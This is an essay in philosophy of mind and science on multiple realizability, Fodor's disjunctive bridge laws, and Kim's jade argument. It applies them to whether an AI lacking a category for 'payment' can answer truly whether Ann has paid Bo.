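# Multiple realizability and disjunctive kinds: can a question-answering AI answer truly about human concepts that match no single kind in its own ontology?

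## The question and the notions it needs

Multiple realizability means that one concept can apply to things of very different physical types, because the concept depends on what a thing does and not on what it is made of. Philosophers of mind took up the idea in the 1960s, in a dispute over whether pain is a state of the brain. It also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people ask an AI questions in human concepts, and the AI may describe the world in different ones.

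Someone might ask such a machine, "Has Ann paid Bo?" Ann owes Bo twenty dollars. She could hand him banknotes, write him a cheque, or order a transfer that changes two entries in a bank's ledger. In colonial New England she could have given him wampum, shell beads that served as money there. The philosopher Jerry Fodor used wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques as examples in *Special Sciences* (1974), where he pointed out that a physical description covering all monetary exchanges would have to be "wildly disjunctive", a long string of alternatives joined by "or".

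Now suppose that the machine has a category for each of these physical processes but none for payment. It follows the shells, the paper, the ink and the charges on the bank's disks in finer detail than Ann or Bo could, and it predicts well where each of them will go next. A language model picks up the word "payment" from human writing and uses it fluently, but the supposition is about the categories the machine uses to track events.

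### Concepts, realizers and kinds

An ontology here is the set of categories in which a person, a theory or a machine describes the world. Bo's ontology includes debts and payments, while the machine's includes movements of paper and changes of magnetic state. Two ontologies can differ without causing trouble. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger 2024) gives the standard example that everything that is water is H2O and everything that is H2O is water. A machine that had only the chemical category could therefore still answer "Is there water in the glass?" by substituting H2O for water, even though the two concepts differ. But the machine's ontology has no single category to substitute for payment.

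This is because payment is a functional concept, one that picks out its instances by what they do. Mousetraps are a stock example, since a spring trap and a glue board have little in common except that both catch mice. The *Payment* entry on ACT Wiki, a reference site for corporate treasurers, defines payment broadly as the payor's transfer of a monetary claim on a party acceptable to the payee. Banknotes and bank balances appear in that definition only as the typical forms of such a claim.

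Functional definitions can differ in the function they specify. The British financial regulator's glossary (FCA) defines a *payment transaction* as any act of placing, transferring or withdrawing funds, whether or not anyone owed the money. By that definition, a birthday gift of money from Ann to Bo would count as a payment, even though it would not settle the twenty dollars she owes him. So the question of whether Ann has paid Bo needs a fixed sense before it can have a true answer. Here "Ann has paid Bo" means that she has discharged her debt by a transfer that Bo accepts. Any vagueness left in this sense belongs to the human concept, and no amount of physical detail on the machine's side will remove it.

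A realizer is a state that, on a given occasion, does what a functional concept requires. If Ann pays her debt to Bo on Friday with two ten-dollar notes, the realizer is, roughly, her handing Bo the notes. Multiple realizability requires more than numerical difference between realizers. Notes with other serial numbers would be different objects, but they would do the job in the same way. Polger's definition requires realizers that are "relevantly different", as a string of shells and a change in a database are.

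The distinction between types and tokens makes this easier to state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates it with the string "1 1 2", which contains three tokens (particular numerals) but only two types. Ann's handover on Friday is a token, a particular event, and if she paid Bo again next month by bank transfer, that would be another. Bo puts both under one type, payment, while the machine puts them under two different types.

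Token identity is the claim that each particular event described in higher-level terms is identical with some event in lower-level terms. Fodor defended a version he called "token physicalism", the claim that all the events that the sciences talk about are physical events. If this holds for payments, the machine's model may already contain Ann's payment under another description, even though the machine has no type for payments.

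The extension of a predicate is the set of things it applies to. The extension of "is a payment" includes every past transaction in shells or silver, and future ones in media not yet invented. A kind is a category that figures in laws and so supports inference from some of its members to others. A set can be too arbitrary to be a kind. Fodor's example is the class of things transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower, which has an extension even though no science has a law about its members as such. Economics does have generalizations about monetary exchange, such as Gresham's law, that bad money drives good money out of circulation. An economist who has confirmed the law for some exchanges has reason to expect it to hold for others.

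Fodor tied kinds to particular sciences. Roughly, a predicate names a kind for a science if it appears in that science's own laws. He conceded that this makes the notion of a kind as unclear as the notions of law and theory it depends on. Tying kinds to sciences is still useful because payment can then be a kind for economics, and for Bo, without being one for physics or for a machine whose working categories resemble those of physics.

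Such a machine can use a disjunctive predicate, one of the form "is P1 or P2 or P3", in place of the concept of payment. The predicate might be "is a handover of shells, or a handover of printed paper, or a change in certain stored charges". A disjunctive predicate is heterogeneous when its members are too unlike to form a kind, and open-ended when nobody can list all its members in advance. The predicate that matches payment appears to be both heterogeneous and open-ended.

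### Putnam's argument from pain

Hilary Putnam established the idea in philosophy with *The nature of mental states*, a 1967 paper he later republished in the same collection as Putnam (1975). He argued against the theory that pain is a physical and chemical state of the brain. To defend that theory, he said, one has to specify a state such that any organism is in pain if and only if its brain is in that state. The state must be possible for the brains of mammals, reptiles and molluscs, but not for the brain of any creature that cannot feel pain. Putnam included molluscs because octopuses are molluscs and he was sure they feel pain. It must also be a matter of natural law that the state occurs in any extraterrestrial that can feel pain.

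Putnam allowed that such a state might exist. Evolution produced nearly the same structure in the eyes of octopuses and mammals from different kinds of cells, and it might conceivably have done the same for pain. But the theory he was attacking covered every psychological state, so one counterexample would refute it. He thought it overwhelmingly probable that some state common to mammals and octopuses, such as hunger, has a different physical correlate in each. He proposed instead that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, specified by the probabilities with which it leads, given various sensory inputs, to other states and to behaviour. This specification leaves open what physically realizes the state, much as "discharges the debt" leaves open whether shells or paper change hands.

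Putnam's opponent could reply by defining "the mammal's state or the octopus's state" as a single physical state. Putnam dismissed this in half a sentence as ad hoc and not worth taking seriously. Jaegwon Kim later gave a reason to reject it, which is that a disjunction of unlike states is not a kind. Fodor used the same unlikeness to argue against bridge laws, which would link a predicate such as "is a payment" to a predicate of physics.

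The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* points out that Putnam's passage about brains refers to physical "correlates" and does not use the word "realization". The encyclopedia gives a stricter definition, on which a type M is multiply realizable if and only if it is possible for tokens of some type P to realize tokens of M, it is possible for tokens of some type Q to do so, and P and Q are distinct types. Multiple realization also requires that the different realizers actually exist.

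Philosophers dispute how often brains provide actual cases of multiple realization. Polger describes an experiment in which researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could still see to some extent. Sceptics replied that these animals saw far worse than normal ferrets, and that the rewired cortex had developed some of the anatomy of visual cortex. On that reading, the function was not quite the same and the realizer was not clearly different. Payment is a safer example than pain or sight, because nobody expects closer study of wampum and bank servers to reveal a shared mechanism.

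### Where a payment ends

The realizer of Ann's payment includes more than the passing of two notes or the change in a ledger described so far. If someone copied the bank's database onto a test machine and made the same change there, Bo would be no richer. The original entry pays him because the bank honours it, the law recognises it, and other people will accept the balance from him as payment.

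*Two Views of Realization* (Wilson 2001) distinguishes core from total realizations. A core realization is the part of a system that most obviously plays the causal role. A total realization is the larger state of the system that contains the core and, given normal background conditions, suffices for the property in question. It is "wide" when it extends beyond the individual who has the property. Social actions are Wilson's clearest cases. A person who signs a piece of paper may be withdrawing money from a bank, casting a vote or committing a felony, depending on the banking, electoral or legal system around the signature. So not only can physically different events all be payments, but nearly identical events can be a payment in one place and something else in another.

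Whether a cheque pays a debt can depend on facts beyond the paper itself. Under the *Maine Revised Statutes*, unless the parties agree otherwise, a cashier's cheque that Bo takes for the debt discharges it just as cash would. An ordinary cheque may look much the same, but it only suspends the debt until the bank pays, certifies or refuses the cheque. On the evening after Ann hands over an ordinary cheque, a plain "yes" to the question would therefore be wrong, although the event that will settle the matter has yet to happen and will happen elsewhere.

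Wampum illustrates the same point over a longer period. According to the Satoshi Nakamoto Institute's *Shelling Out*, a popular essay on the origins of money and not an authoritative source on colonial law, the shells stopped being legal tender in New England but were still used as a medium of exchange, in some cases into the twentieth century. If that is right, the shells lost their legal standing without physically changing.

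Each item on the machine's list has to include the relevant surroundings, or the list will include test databases and bad cheques. It makes little difference to the machine whether philosophers count those surroundings as part of the realizer or as background to a realizer that is only the slip of paper or the string of shells. Wilson thought the parallel appeal to background in the case of minds proves too much, because if enough is treated as background, a single firing neuron could count as the realizer of pain, of anxiety or of the belief that trees are green. Token identity survives only if the physical token also includes the surroundings. The physical event that was Ann's payment includes more than the movement of the paper, so a machine that modelled only the paper would not have that event in its model.

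### Many states in the world, many features in the machine

Everything so far supports the claim that one human concept covers many types of state in the world as the machine describes it. This claim about the world is easily confused with the claim that many of the machine's internal features encode one concept. In a neural network, an internal feature is a pattern of activity that correlates with some property of what the network is processing.

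Either of the two claims can be true while the other is false. Suppose that a network has one feature that responds to photographs of water, another that responds to the word "water" and a third that responds to the formula H2O. Three features then encode one concept, but the stuff in the world is all of one kind, and the question about the glass is as easy as before. Or suppose that a network has a single feature that becomes active at handovers of shells, handovers of banknotes and bank transfers. Payments would still be as physically varied as ever. But if the feature tracked payments and not, say, the word "paid", the network would have something close to a category for payment, and the supposition about the machine would be false of it.

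If a machine has many features for the concept of payment, its representation of payment is multiply realized, which is a separate matter from the multiple realizability of payment itself. The same could be true of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Terence Horgan's 1993 suggestion that the mental states we attribute to one another might have radically different neural realizers even within one person at one moment, though he insisted that nobody yet knew. Even if this were true of Bo's thoughts about money, we couldn't infer from it whether shells resemble banknotes.

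The question about Ann and Bo depends on the claim about the world, whereas most of the laboratory evidence concerns the insides of networks. That evidence can help establish whether a given machine has a category for payment, and so whether the problem arises for that machine, but it cannot establish how much payments have in common.

A person asks a machine whether a functional concept applies to a particular case. No category in the machine's ontology has the same extension as that concept. The ontology does have categories for the concept's realizers, including their surroundings, but these realizers differ too much to form a kind, and nobody could list them all in advance. The concept therefore matches only an open-ended disjunction of the machine's categories. The question is whether the machine's answer can be true.

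## Fodor's argument that one concept can cover physically unlike events

The machine in the example can describe each payment but has no category for payments. Fodor thought physics was in much the same position with respect to economics, and in *Special Sciences* he argued that this was no defect in economics. The special sciences are, roughly, all the sciences other than physics. Many philosophers of the time expected every true theory in these sciences to reduce to physics in the long run. Fodor found it curious that, on this view, the more a special science succeeds, the more it ought to disappear.

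Fodor thought this expectation came from confusing two claims. The first is that physics is general, meaning that every event any science deals with is a physical event and obeys physical laws. The second is that the categories of every science have counterparts among the categories of physics. Fodor accepted the first claim, but argued that the second does not follow from it and that the counterparts are usually missing.

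### What a reduction would require

Suppose that economics contains a law S1 → S2, which Fodor read as "all S1 situations bring about S2 situations". To reduce this law to physics, he said, one needs three more laws:

- S1 ↔ P1
- S2 ↔ P2
- P1 → P2

Here P1 and P2 are predicates of physics, P1 → P2 is an ordinary physical law, and the two laws with double arrows are the bridge laws. The economic law follows from these three laws because any S1 situation is a P1 situation, P1 situations bring about P2 situations, and any P2 situation is an S2 situation. A whole science reduces to physics when every one of its laws does. The reduction can go through other sciences, as psychology might reduce to neurology and neurology to biochemistry, because a chain of bridge laws can connect a science to physics just as a single bridge law can.

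Fodor took the double arrow in a bridge law to state an identity between events, so that every event of something's being S1 is identical with some event of its being P1, and vice versa. He thought it too weak to say only that, as a matter of law, whatever satisfies S1 also satisfies P1. A dualist could accept that, since pain might always accompany a certain brain state and still not be a physical event. A bridge law also has to hold in every case the laws of nature allow, including cases that never occur.

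### Three claims of different strength

Token physicalism requires only that each event be a physical event. Type physicalism is, roughly, the claim that every *property* mentioned in the laws of any science is a physical property. Reductivism, which Fodor argues against, combines token physicalism with the assumption that each kind predicate in a completed special science corresponds to a kind predicate in a completed physics.

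Token physicalism is the weakest of these. Reductivism includes it by definition. Type physicalism entails it if an event is just something's having a property at a time, since the event will be physical whenever the property is. Token physicalism entails neither of the other two. Ann's payment on Friday may be the same event as a handover of two notes, and her payment next month the same event as a change of charges in a bank's computers. Both identities can be true even if no physical property makes both events payments. In Fodor's terms, the identity of two events does not guarantee the identity of the properties involved.

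Whether type physicalism is a stronger or weaker claim than reductivism depends on what counts as a physical property, and Fodor did not rank the two. If "is a handover of shells or a handover of notes" expresses a physical property, then being a payment might be a disjunctive physical property of this sort. It would still not be a physical *kind*, so type physicalism could be true of payment while reductivism was false of it.

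### Why the bridge laws are usually missing

If reductivism is true, every kind in economics applies to exactly the same things as some kind in physics, and does so by law. Fodor gave three reasons for doubting this. First, scientists can often make interesting generalizations about events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common. Second, whether those descriptions have anything in common often makes no difference to whether the generalization is true or how well the evidence confirms it. Third, the work of the special sciences is largely to make such generalizations. He counted a generalization as interesting if, for example, it supports counterfactuals, meaning that it tells us what would have happened in cases that did not arise.

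Fodor's example was Gresham's law. When two forms of money have the same face value but one is worth more as metal, people spend the worse one and keep the better one, so the better one drops out of circulation. Fodor took the law to cover all monetary exchanges, whether in shells or coins. He was willing to believe that each exchange also has a physical description under which it obeys physical laws. But economists are not interested in what these exchanges have in common physically. Fodor said that monetary exchange could turn out to match a physical kind, but that this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale".

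Fodor imagined an immortal "econophysicist" who looks back when history is over and might find a physical predicate that had in fact applied to all monetary exchanges and to nothing else. Such a predicate must exist if physics is general. But the econophysicist could show that it was the right one only by checking the cases one by one, and it would almost certainly not name a kind in physics. It would be even less likely to give a bridge law, because a law would also have to cover all the systems of exchange that people could have set up but never did.

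Fodor thought that psychology was in the same position with respect to neurology, though he had less evidence for this because researchers in 1974 knew only the roughest correspondences between types of psychological state and types of neural state. He cited the physiological psychologist Karl Lashley for the view that a nervous system may reach the same psychological end by many neural means. He also appealed to automata. If a machine without neurons could satisfy the predicates of psychology, no predicate of neurology could match them by law. Progress in computer simulation could then refute the unity of science.

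Fodor's argument gives reasons to expect bridge laws to be rare. He did not claim that these reasons were conclusive, since the world could turn out to have a physical kind for every economic one.

### A bridge with a disjunction in it

Fodor wanted a picture of the sciences that kept token physicalism without requiring the missing laws. He replaced the bridge law with a weaker statement:

- S ↔ P1 or P2 or … or Pn

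This means that every event of something's being S is identical with an event that satisfies at least one of the physical predicates on the right. Because the disjunction does not name a kind in physics, Fodor denied that the statement is a law and required only that it be true.

The physical laws connect the disjuncts one at a time. Suppose S1 corresponds to the P disjunction and S2 to another disjunction, P\*1 or P\*2 or … or P\*m. If S1 → S2 has no exceptions, physics must contain a law leading from P1 to some member of the P\* disjunction, another from P2 to some member of it, and so on. Each disjunct is therefore a kind in physics, although the whole disjunction is not.

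A creditor who has been paid usually stops asking for the money. If Ann pays her debt to Bo in notes, he sees them, puts them in his wallet and does not mention the debt again. If she pays by bank transfer, charges change in a bank's computer, a message lights up Bo's phone, and again he does not mention the debt. The two physical processes have little in common, but each follows physical laws and ends with Bo no longer asking.

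An opponent could now object that reductivism is viable again. If P1 leads by law to one result and P2 to another, the opponent would say, then it is a law that P1 or P2 leads to one result or the other. The logic looks sound, since "if P then R" and "if Q then S" together entail "if P or Q, then R or S". The disjunctions would then appear in a law, so by Fodor's own test they would name kinds.

Fodor replied that combining two laws into a disjunctive statement preserves their truth but not their lawfulness. He thought it a law that sunlight falling on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and also a law that friction causes heat. He did not think it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat, although the statement is true. Anyone who rejects this reply must accept that some laws contain predicates that do not name kinds,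 and will need a new account of what a kind is. Fodor admitted that he had none to offer. Kim agreed in 1992 that a disjunction of unlike states is not a kind, but argued that pain, if it is equivalent to such a disjunction, cannot be a kind either, and Fodor replied in 1997.

If someone only wants to know whether Ann has paid Bo, it matters less whether the bridge statement is a law or merely true. "This was a handover of notes in suitable surroundings, so it was a payment" is a good inference if the bridge statement is true, even if it is not a law. Whether it is a law becomes important when the machine has to generalize from payments it has encountered to new forms of payment.

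### Exceptions

The disjunctive schema also explains why the laws of the special sciences have exceptions. On the original schema, an exception to S1 → S2 would require either a bridge law or the physical law to fail. If a bridge law failed, some economic event might not be the physical event it was supposed to be, which would threaten token physicalism. A failure of the physical law would contradict Fodor's assumption that the basic laws of physics have no exceptions.

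On the disjunctive schema, neither has to fail. An exception occurs when S1 is realized by a state that no physical law connects with any realizer of S2. Suppose Ann's transfer arrives the night Bo's phone breaks, and in the morning he asks her for the twenty dollars again. She has paid him and he is still asking, so the generalization about creditors has an exception, although no physical law has been broken.

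Economists could avoid exceptions to their laws by recognising a separate kind of monetary system for each physical realization. Fodor objected that they could then say nothing about monetary systems in general. In practice, scientists keep the broad kinds, accept the exceptions, and expect a lower-level science to explain them.

The case of the broken phone also shows the risk of identifying payments by their usual effects, such as creditors no longer asking for money. A machine that did this would be right most of the time, but it would be wrong exactly where the human generalization has exceptions. In this case, it would tell Ann that she still owed Bo money.

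### What token identity gives a translator

A translator is a component that takes the machine's description of the world and answers questions put in human terms. If token physicalism is true of payments, and the machine's model covers enough of the surroundings, then its description of Friday already includes Ann's payment, so the translator does not have to find anything the physical description left out.

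The account of Friday would include Ann's handing over the notes, her handing over the salt, and billions of changes of charge in the bank's computers. Token identity implies that one of these events is the payment, but it provides no rule for finding which one. The econophysicist's list would identify the payment, but whoever compiled the list first had to recognise each exchange as monetary.

More detail would not help either. Fodor considered the suggestion that we have psychology only because neurons are small and hidden inside the skull. He answered that even if brains were on the outside, we "wouldn't know what to look for", because we lack a theory that sorts neural events by their psychological types. The machine in the example is like an observer who can see everyone's brain.

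A partial rule is easier to get than a complete one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Robert Richardson argued in 1979 that the classic account of reduction requires only one-way conditionals, which state physical conditions sufficient for the higher-level predicate. Whether or not he is right about reduction, such conditionals would be useful to a translator. "Any handover of legal tender in these surroundings, for this debt, is a payment" lets the translator answer "yes" whenever the conditions hold. When they don't, the translator cannot conclude "no", because Ann may have paid in a way the conditionals don't cover.

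Fodor argued that correlations between types are not the only possible evidence for token physicalism. He said that if psychological events of one type always occurred together with neural events of different types, this would support token physicalism just as well, provided that these unlike realizers shared whatever properties psychologists use to sort psychological events. If psychologists sorted them by their effects on behaviour, the neural events would need to have the same effects. Neurology might itself explain why such different events do.

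Payments are alike in discharging debts, but a rule telling the machine to look for events that discharge debts would help only if the machine could already recognise debts. "Discharges a debt" is an economic description too, so the rule explains one human concept by means of another. In the machine's terms, that description corresponds to another disjunction, made up of the various ways in which courts, banks and creditors come to treat a debt as closed.

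Some philosophers doubt that token identity can hold without type identity. Hemmo and Shenker, who defend a form of type identity they call Flat Physicalism, claim that genuine multiple realization implies dualism about tokens. If shells and bank charges had no physical feature in common, whatever made both payments might seem to be something nonphysical. Fodor would presumably reply that any two things, however different in structure, are alike in indefinitely many ways. Payments are alike in how each event is connected to its surroundings, and those connections are physical even if no single physical predicate covers them all.

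### The objection from grain

Fodor's argument depends on the premise that a single higher-level kind has physically unlike realizers. In *Multiple Realizability Revisited* (1997), Bechtel and Mundale argued that this premise is appealing in the case of minds because philosophers describe mental states more coarsely than brain states. Philosophers count a hungry person and a hungry octopus as being in the same mental state, but they treat any difference between the two brains as a difference in brain state. The brains may also be alike when described as coarsely as the mental states, and the hungers differ when described as finely as the brains, since people and octopuses seek different foods in different ways. Bechtel and Mundale's longer article, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), develops this explanation.

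Their evidence came from the way neuroscientists map brains. In the early twentieth century, Korbinian Brodmann published a map of 47 areas of the human cortex. He worked from 55 species in 11 orders of mammals and gave the same number to areas he took to correspond across species. Later researchers studied vision mainly in macaques and assumed that the results would carry over to people. Brain-imaging studies average the activity of many subjects, and the averages would show very little if each subject's brain did the same task differently.

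These practices show that mammalian brains have much in common, but it is less clear that they count against multiple realization. *Testing Multiple Realizability*, a reply to Bechtel and Mundale, objects that they relied on homologous traits, which species inherit from a common ancestor and which would be expected to be alike anyway. The relevant evidence would come from traits that evolved separately, so Putnam's octopus is a better test than the macaque. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Carrie Figdor pointed to contrary imaging results, in which different brain areas are active in different people doing the same task, or in one person on different occasions.

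How much this affects the machine depends on the concept. If Bechtel and Mundale are right about mammals, a machine that classified brain activity the way neuroscientists do might have one category that matched pain in people, dogs and macaques. Questions about pain in those animals would be as easy as the question about water and H2O, but questions about pain in octopuses might remain hard.

Payments are harder to unify by adjusting the grain of description. A handover of shells and a change in a database are alike if we describe both coarsely enough, say as "a physical change involving two people's surroundings", but that description also fits events that are not payments, such as a sneeze. We can also divide the human concept more finely, as lawyers do when they distinguish a cashier's cheque from an ordinary one. Bechtel and Mundale themselves held that two things are the same or different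 only with respect to some purpose. Bo wants to know whether the debt is gone, and for that purpose notes and transfers are the same.

### Shapiro's dilemma

In *Multiple Realizations* (2000), Lawrence Shapiro argued that in apparent cases of multiple realization, either the realizers are alike in the ways that matter, and the kind is not multiply realized, or they are unlike, and the kind is of little scientific use. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one differ in composition, but both metals are rigid enough to pull a cork, and nothing else about them matters to the job, so they are not different realizations of a corkscrew. According to Shapiro, two devices that do the same job by really different means will have few causally relevant properties in common, so few laws will be true of both. The laws that remain are "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can catch mice.

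Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, replied that biology is full of realizers that differ in causally relevant ways. Natural selection favours a structure for its effects, so it cannot discriminate between different structures with the same effects. Competitors also keep changing the problem to be solved, which leads to new solutions. His example was the generalization that all genes are DNA. Biologists had to add RNA, a similar molecule, when they discovered retroviruses. They later found that prions, the proteins that cause mad cow disease, pass on their shape without any nucleic acid. Rosenberg expected the realizers of social and behavioural kinds to change even faster.

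This answers the charge that genuine multiple realization is rare, but it supports Fodor only in part. Rosenberg agreed with Shapiro that functional kinds do not figure in substantive laws, because any generalization about their realizers holds only until evolution produces another way to perform the function. Shapiro had suggested that kinds such as *eye* are still useful for grouping things worth comparing. Rosenberg objected that this makes such kinds part of what scientists have to explain and leaves them no role in the explanation. He concluded that if there are no laws about functional kinds, defenders of the special sciences need a new account of how those sciences explain anything.

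Money may support more predictions than mousetraps do. Guala, in *Social Kinds*, accepts that money is multiply realized but denies that its instances share only one dull property. Money serves as a medium of exchange, a store of value and a unit of account, and he argues that how it serves one of these functions affects how it serves the others. Such interactions would produce similar patterns in societies with no common history. *The Special Science Dilemma and How Culture Solves It* argues that instances of ideologies, religions and folk wisdom resemble one another because people copied them from earlier ones. Either explanation would let a physically varied kind support predictions.

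Shapiro's dilemma also has limited bearing on the translator, because it concerns whether a kind is useful to science. If payments had nothing interesting in common except that they discharge debts, the kind would be of little use to economists, but there would still be a fact about whether Ann had paid Bo.

### Stricter criteria

Polger and Shapiro (2016) turned these doubts into a test in *The Multiple Realization Book*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, multiple realization requires "relevantly the same function performed in relevantly different ways". The differences must contribute to the sameness of function, not just explain why the two things function a little differently. In a 2012 paper, they had also required the differences between realizers to be greater than the individual differences that the higher-level science already recognises.

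Few of the usual examples from psychology pass this test. People with normal colour vision have slightly different light-sensitive pigments in their eyes, and other philosophers had offered this as a case of one capacity with several realizers. Polger and Shapiro replied that people whose pigments differ also see colours differently, so the function varies too. They accepted that multiple realization can occur, but argued that it is too rare among mental states to favour functionalism over the view that mental processes are brain processes.

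The test is hard to apply. In 2012 the two philosophers denied that the camera eyes of mammals and the compound eyes of insects were a case of multiple realization, but in 2016 they accepted that they were. Mark Couch complained that they gave two accounts of which differences are relevant, one that defers to scientists' classifications and one that depends on what explains the function. Mazviita Chirimuuta thought they had built the test around corkscrews and so missed how biologists reason about function, for example when a living system keeps working despite changes in its parts.

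Payment seems to pass under any of these readings. Two ten-dollar notes and a twenty-dollar transfer both reduce Ann's debt to zero, so the function can be exactly the same. But they work differently. Notes pay the debt because Bo now holds them and others will accept them, while a transfer pays it because his bank now owes him more. An economist would see little difference between them as ways to settle the debt, although the physical processes are very different.

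The criteria also address a narrower problem than the translator's. In *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond*, Polger and Shapiro say that multiple realization's "job description" is to be incompatible with brain-based theories of the mind. A case can fail to do that job and still cause trouble for a translator. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for example, are not different realizations by Shapiro's standard, but a machine that sorted objects only by chemical composition would have no single category for corkscrews and would need a list of categories to answer a question about them. The translator's problem depends on how the machine's own categories divide things up, whether or not the sciences divide them in the same way.

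### Does Gresham's law cover shells?

Todorović and Bregant (2025), in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, dispute the central example in Fodor's argument. They think it very unlikely that Gresham's law would hold for any currency not made of metal. They argue that the law works because coins have value as metal and people can melt them down. In the early 1390s the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint near the territory of her rival, the Count of Flanders, and had it strike coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Most people accepted either coin, but anyone expert enough to tell them apart could melt the heavier coins, strike lighter ones and keep the difference. Nobody can do this with shells or paper. Todorović and Bregant conclude that Gresham's law has only one physical realizer, metal, and so Fodor's best-known example of multiple realization fails.

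They may be right that Fodor took the scope of Gresham's law for granted. Economists still disagree about when it holds, even for coins. But Guala uses it as one of his two examples of a generalization that holds across historically unrelated societies.

Their claim that metal is a single realizer is weaker. They support it by observing that all metals contain free electrons, which explains why metals conduct electricity. But the mint masters' profit depended on being able to melt and restrike the coins, not on conductivity. It also depended, as Todorović and Bregant themselves say, on a government that enforced the legal ratio between the coins. Without such a government, the same pieces of silver would not have driven each other out of circulation. So even for coins, the physical state that falls under Gresham's law includes officials, courts and mints, which no more share a physical description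 than shells and cheques do.

*Revisiting Fodor's Argument Against the Unity of Science* argues that either Gresham's law is not multiply realized, or the basic sciences also contain multiply realized kinds, in which case multiple realization does not set economics apart. Temperature is the usual example of a physical quantity with several realizers. In a gas it is the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but even a vacuum, which has no molecules, can have a temperature. This argument is a problem for Fodor's claim that economics is autonomous because its kinds are multiply realized, but it does not show that payments are physically alike.

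Fodor partly guarded against objections to his example by writing that a reader who disliked Gresham's law could substitute any true generalization from any conceivable future economics. His argument against reductivism does need some such generalization, because without laws about monetary exchange there would be no economic kind missing from physics. The translator's difficulty does not depend on such a law. Even if Gresham's law held only for silver pennies, people could still pay debts with shells, notes and transfers, and a machine that sorted events by their physics would still have no single category for them.

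## Kim's objection that a disjunction of unlike states is not a kind

Fodor held that pain is a kind in psychology and payment a kind in economics, although the physical states that realize each do not form a kind in any lower-level science. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, doubted that both claims could be true. He argued that if creatures are in pain exactly when they are in one of several unlike physical states, and the unlikeness keeps those states from forming a kind, it should keep pain from being a kind too.

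Kim accepted for the sake of argument that pain has many realizers. For simplicity, he imagined three neural states: Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles, and Nm in Martians. He used N for the disjunction "Nh or Nr or Nm". He thought a longer or even open-ended list would make no difference to his argument.

Kim agreed with Fodor that N is not a kind, but thought Fodor had not shown why. Fodor defined a kind as whatever figures in the laws of a science, so it is circular to say that N cannot appear in laws because it is not a kind. Fodor's example of sunlight and friction makes the conclusion plausible but doesn't explain it, and Kim complained that the phrase "wildly disjunctive" only labels the problem. He found an independent reason in the way evidence supports general statements.

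### Jade

Jade is two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which share their visible properties but have different molecular structures. Kim supposed for the sake of the example that it is a law that jadeite is green and a law that nephrite is green, and asked whether it is also a law that jade is green. This last claim resembles a law in that it supports counterfactuals. If a certain pebble were jade, it would be either jadeite or nephrite, and green in either case.

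Laws are also projectible, meaning that each observed instance gives us more reason to expect the same of unobserved ones. By contrast, Bo can verify that all the coins in his pocket are copper by taking out every coin, but the ones he has already seen give him little reason to expect the next one to be copper.

Suppose geologists check their records and find that all the millions of green samples were jadeite. Kim argued that they should then stop regarding "jade is green" as well confirmed, because they have excellent evidence about jadeite and none about nephrite. Yet every sample was a piece of green jade, and therefore a positive instance of the generalization.

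Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, explains the reasoning with a medical case before criticising Kim. Suppose 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it has helped all of them. Each of them also fits the description "has arthritis or lupus". If the data confirmed that ibuprofen helps everyone with arthritis or lupus, they would also confirm the entailed claim that it helps people with lupus. But the data contain no information about lupus. If generalizations about arbitrary disjunctions were projectible, we could confirm claims about any disease by studying a different one.

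Kim considered the objection that his argument would also count against genuine laws. We can describe emeralds as "African emeralds or non-African emeralds", which seems to turn "emeralds are green" into a conjunction of two separate claims. He replied that disjunctive predicates are a problem only when the things they cover are too unlike. African and non-African emeralds are alike in the respects that matter, so evidence about either group bears on the other.

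The same problem can arise with payments. Suppose a machine has observed ten thousand payments, all bank transfers that left an entry in a bank's records. Each is a positive instance of the generalization "payments leave an entry in a bank's records", but Ann could still pay Bo in cash without any bank recording it.

### An illustration with numbers

Suppose that, before anyone examines a sample, "jadeite is green" and "nephrite is green" each have a probability of 0.5. If the two claims are independent, the probability that both are true is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. Geologists then examine so many green samples of jadeite that "jadeite is green" becomes nearly certain.

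| | "Nephrite is green" | "Jade is green" (both claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, before the samples | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Independent, after the samples | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linked, before the samples | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Linked, after the samples | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the linked case, "nephrite is green" has a probability of 0.9 if jadeite is green and 0.1 if it is not, so its initial probability is still 0.5.

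"Jade is green" doubles in probability in both cases, because learning that one part of a conjunction is true divides the probability of the whole by that part's earlier probability, here 0.5. So a generalization can become more probable without the evidence supporting all of it. In the independent case, the whole gain comes from jadeite. However many samples of jadeite the geologists collect, "jade is green" can never rise above 0.5, because it cannot be more probable than the claim about nephrite, which stays at 0.5. In the linked case, the evidence about jadeite also supports the claim about nephrite, and "jade is green" behaves more like a law.

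Whether the claims are linked depends on what else the geologists know. If they had reason to think that whatever makes jadeite green also makes nephrite green, a figure like 0.9 might be reasonable. Kim thought the difference in molecular structure removes such reasons, since a mineral's structure determines and explains many of its other properties.

### Both are kinds or neither is

Kim thought pain is in the same position as jade. Suppose psychologists have confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals cause anxiety in humans. Kim asked whether we should expect the same of Martians, whose pains have a very different physical mechanism. He argued that we should not if we accept the Physical Realization Thesis. According to this thesis, a creature is in a given mental state when and only when it is in a suitable physical state, and regularities among mental states hold because of causal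 connections among the physical states. Pain makes humans anxious because of the wiring of human brains, and Martian brains are wired differently.

Kim argued that this leaves Fodor with a dilemma. Given the laws of nature, pain occurs exactly when N does, so either both are kinds or neither is. If both are, a physical kind matches pain, and Fodor loses his reason for denying that psychology reduces to a lower-level science. If neither is, there are no laws about pain as such, and psychology is not the unified, autonomous science Fodor took it to be. Kim found it more plausible that neither is a kind, because the physical states explain the mental regularities and not the other way round.

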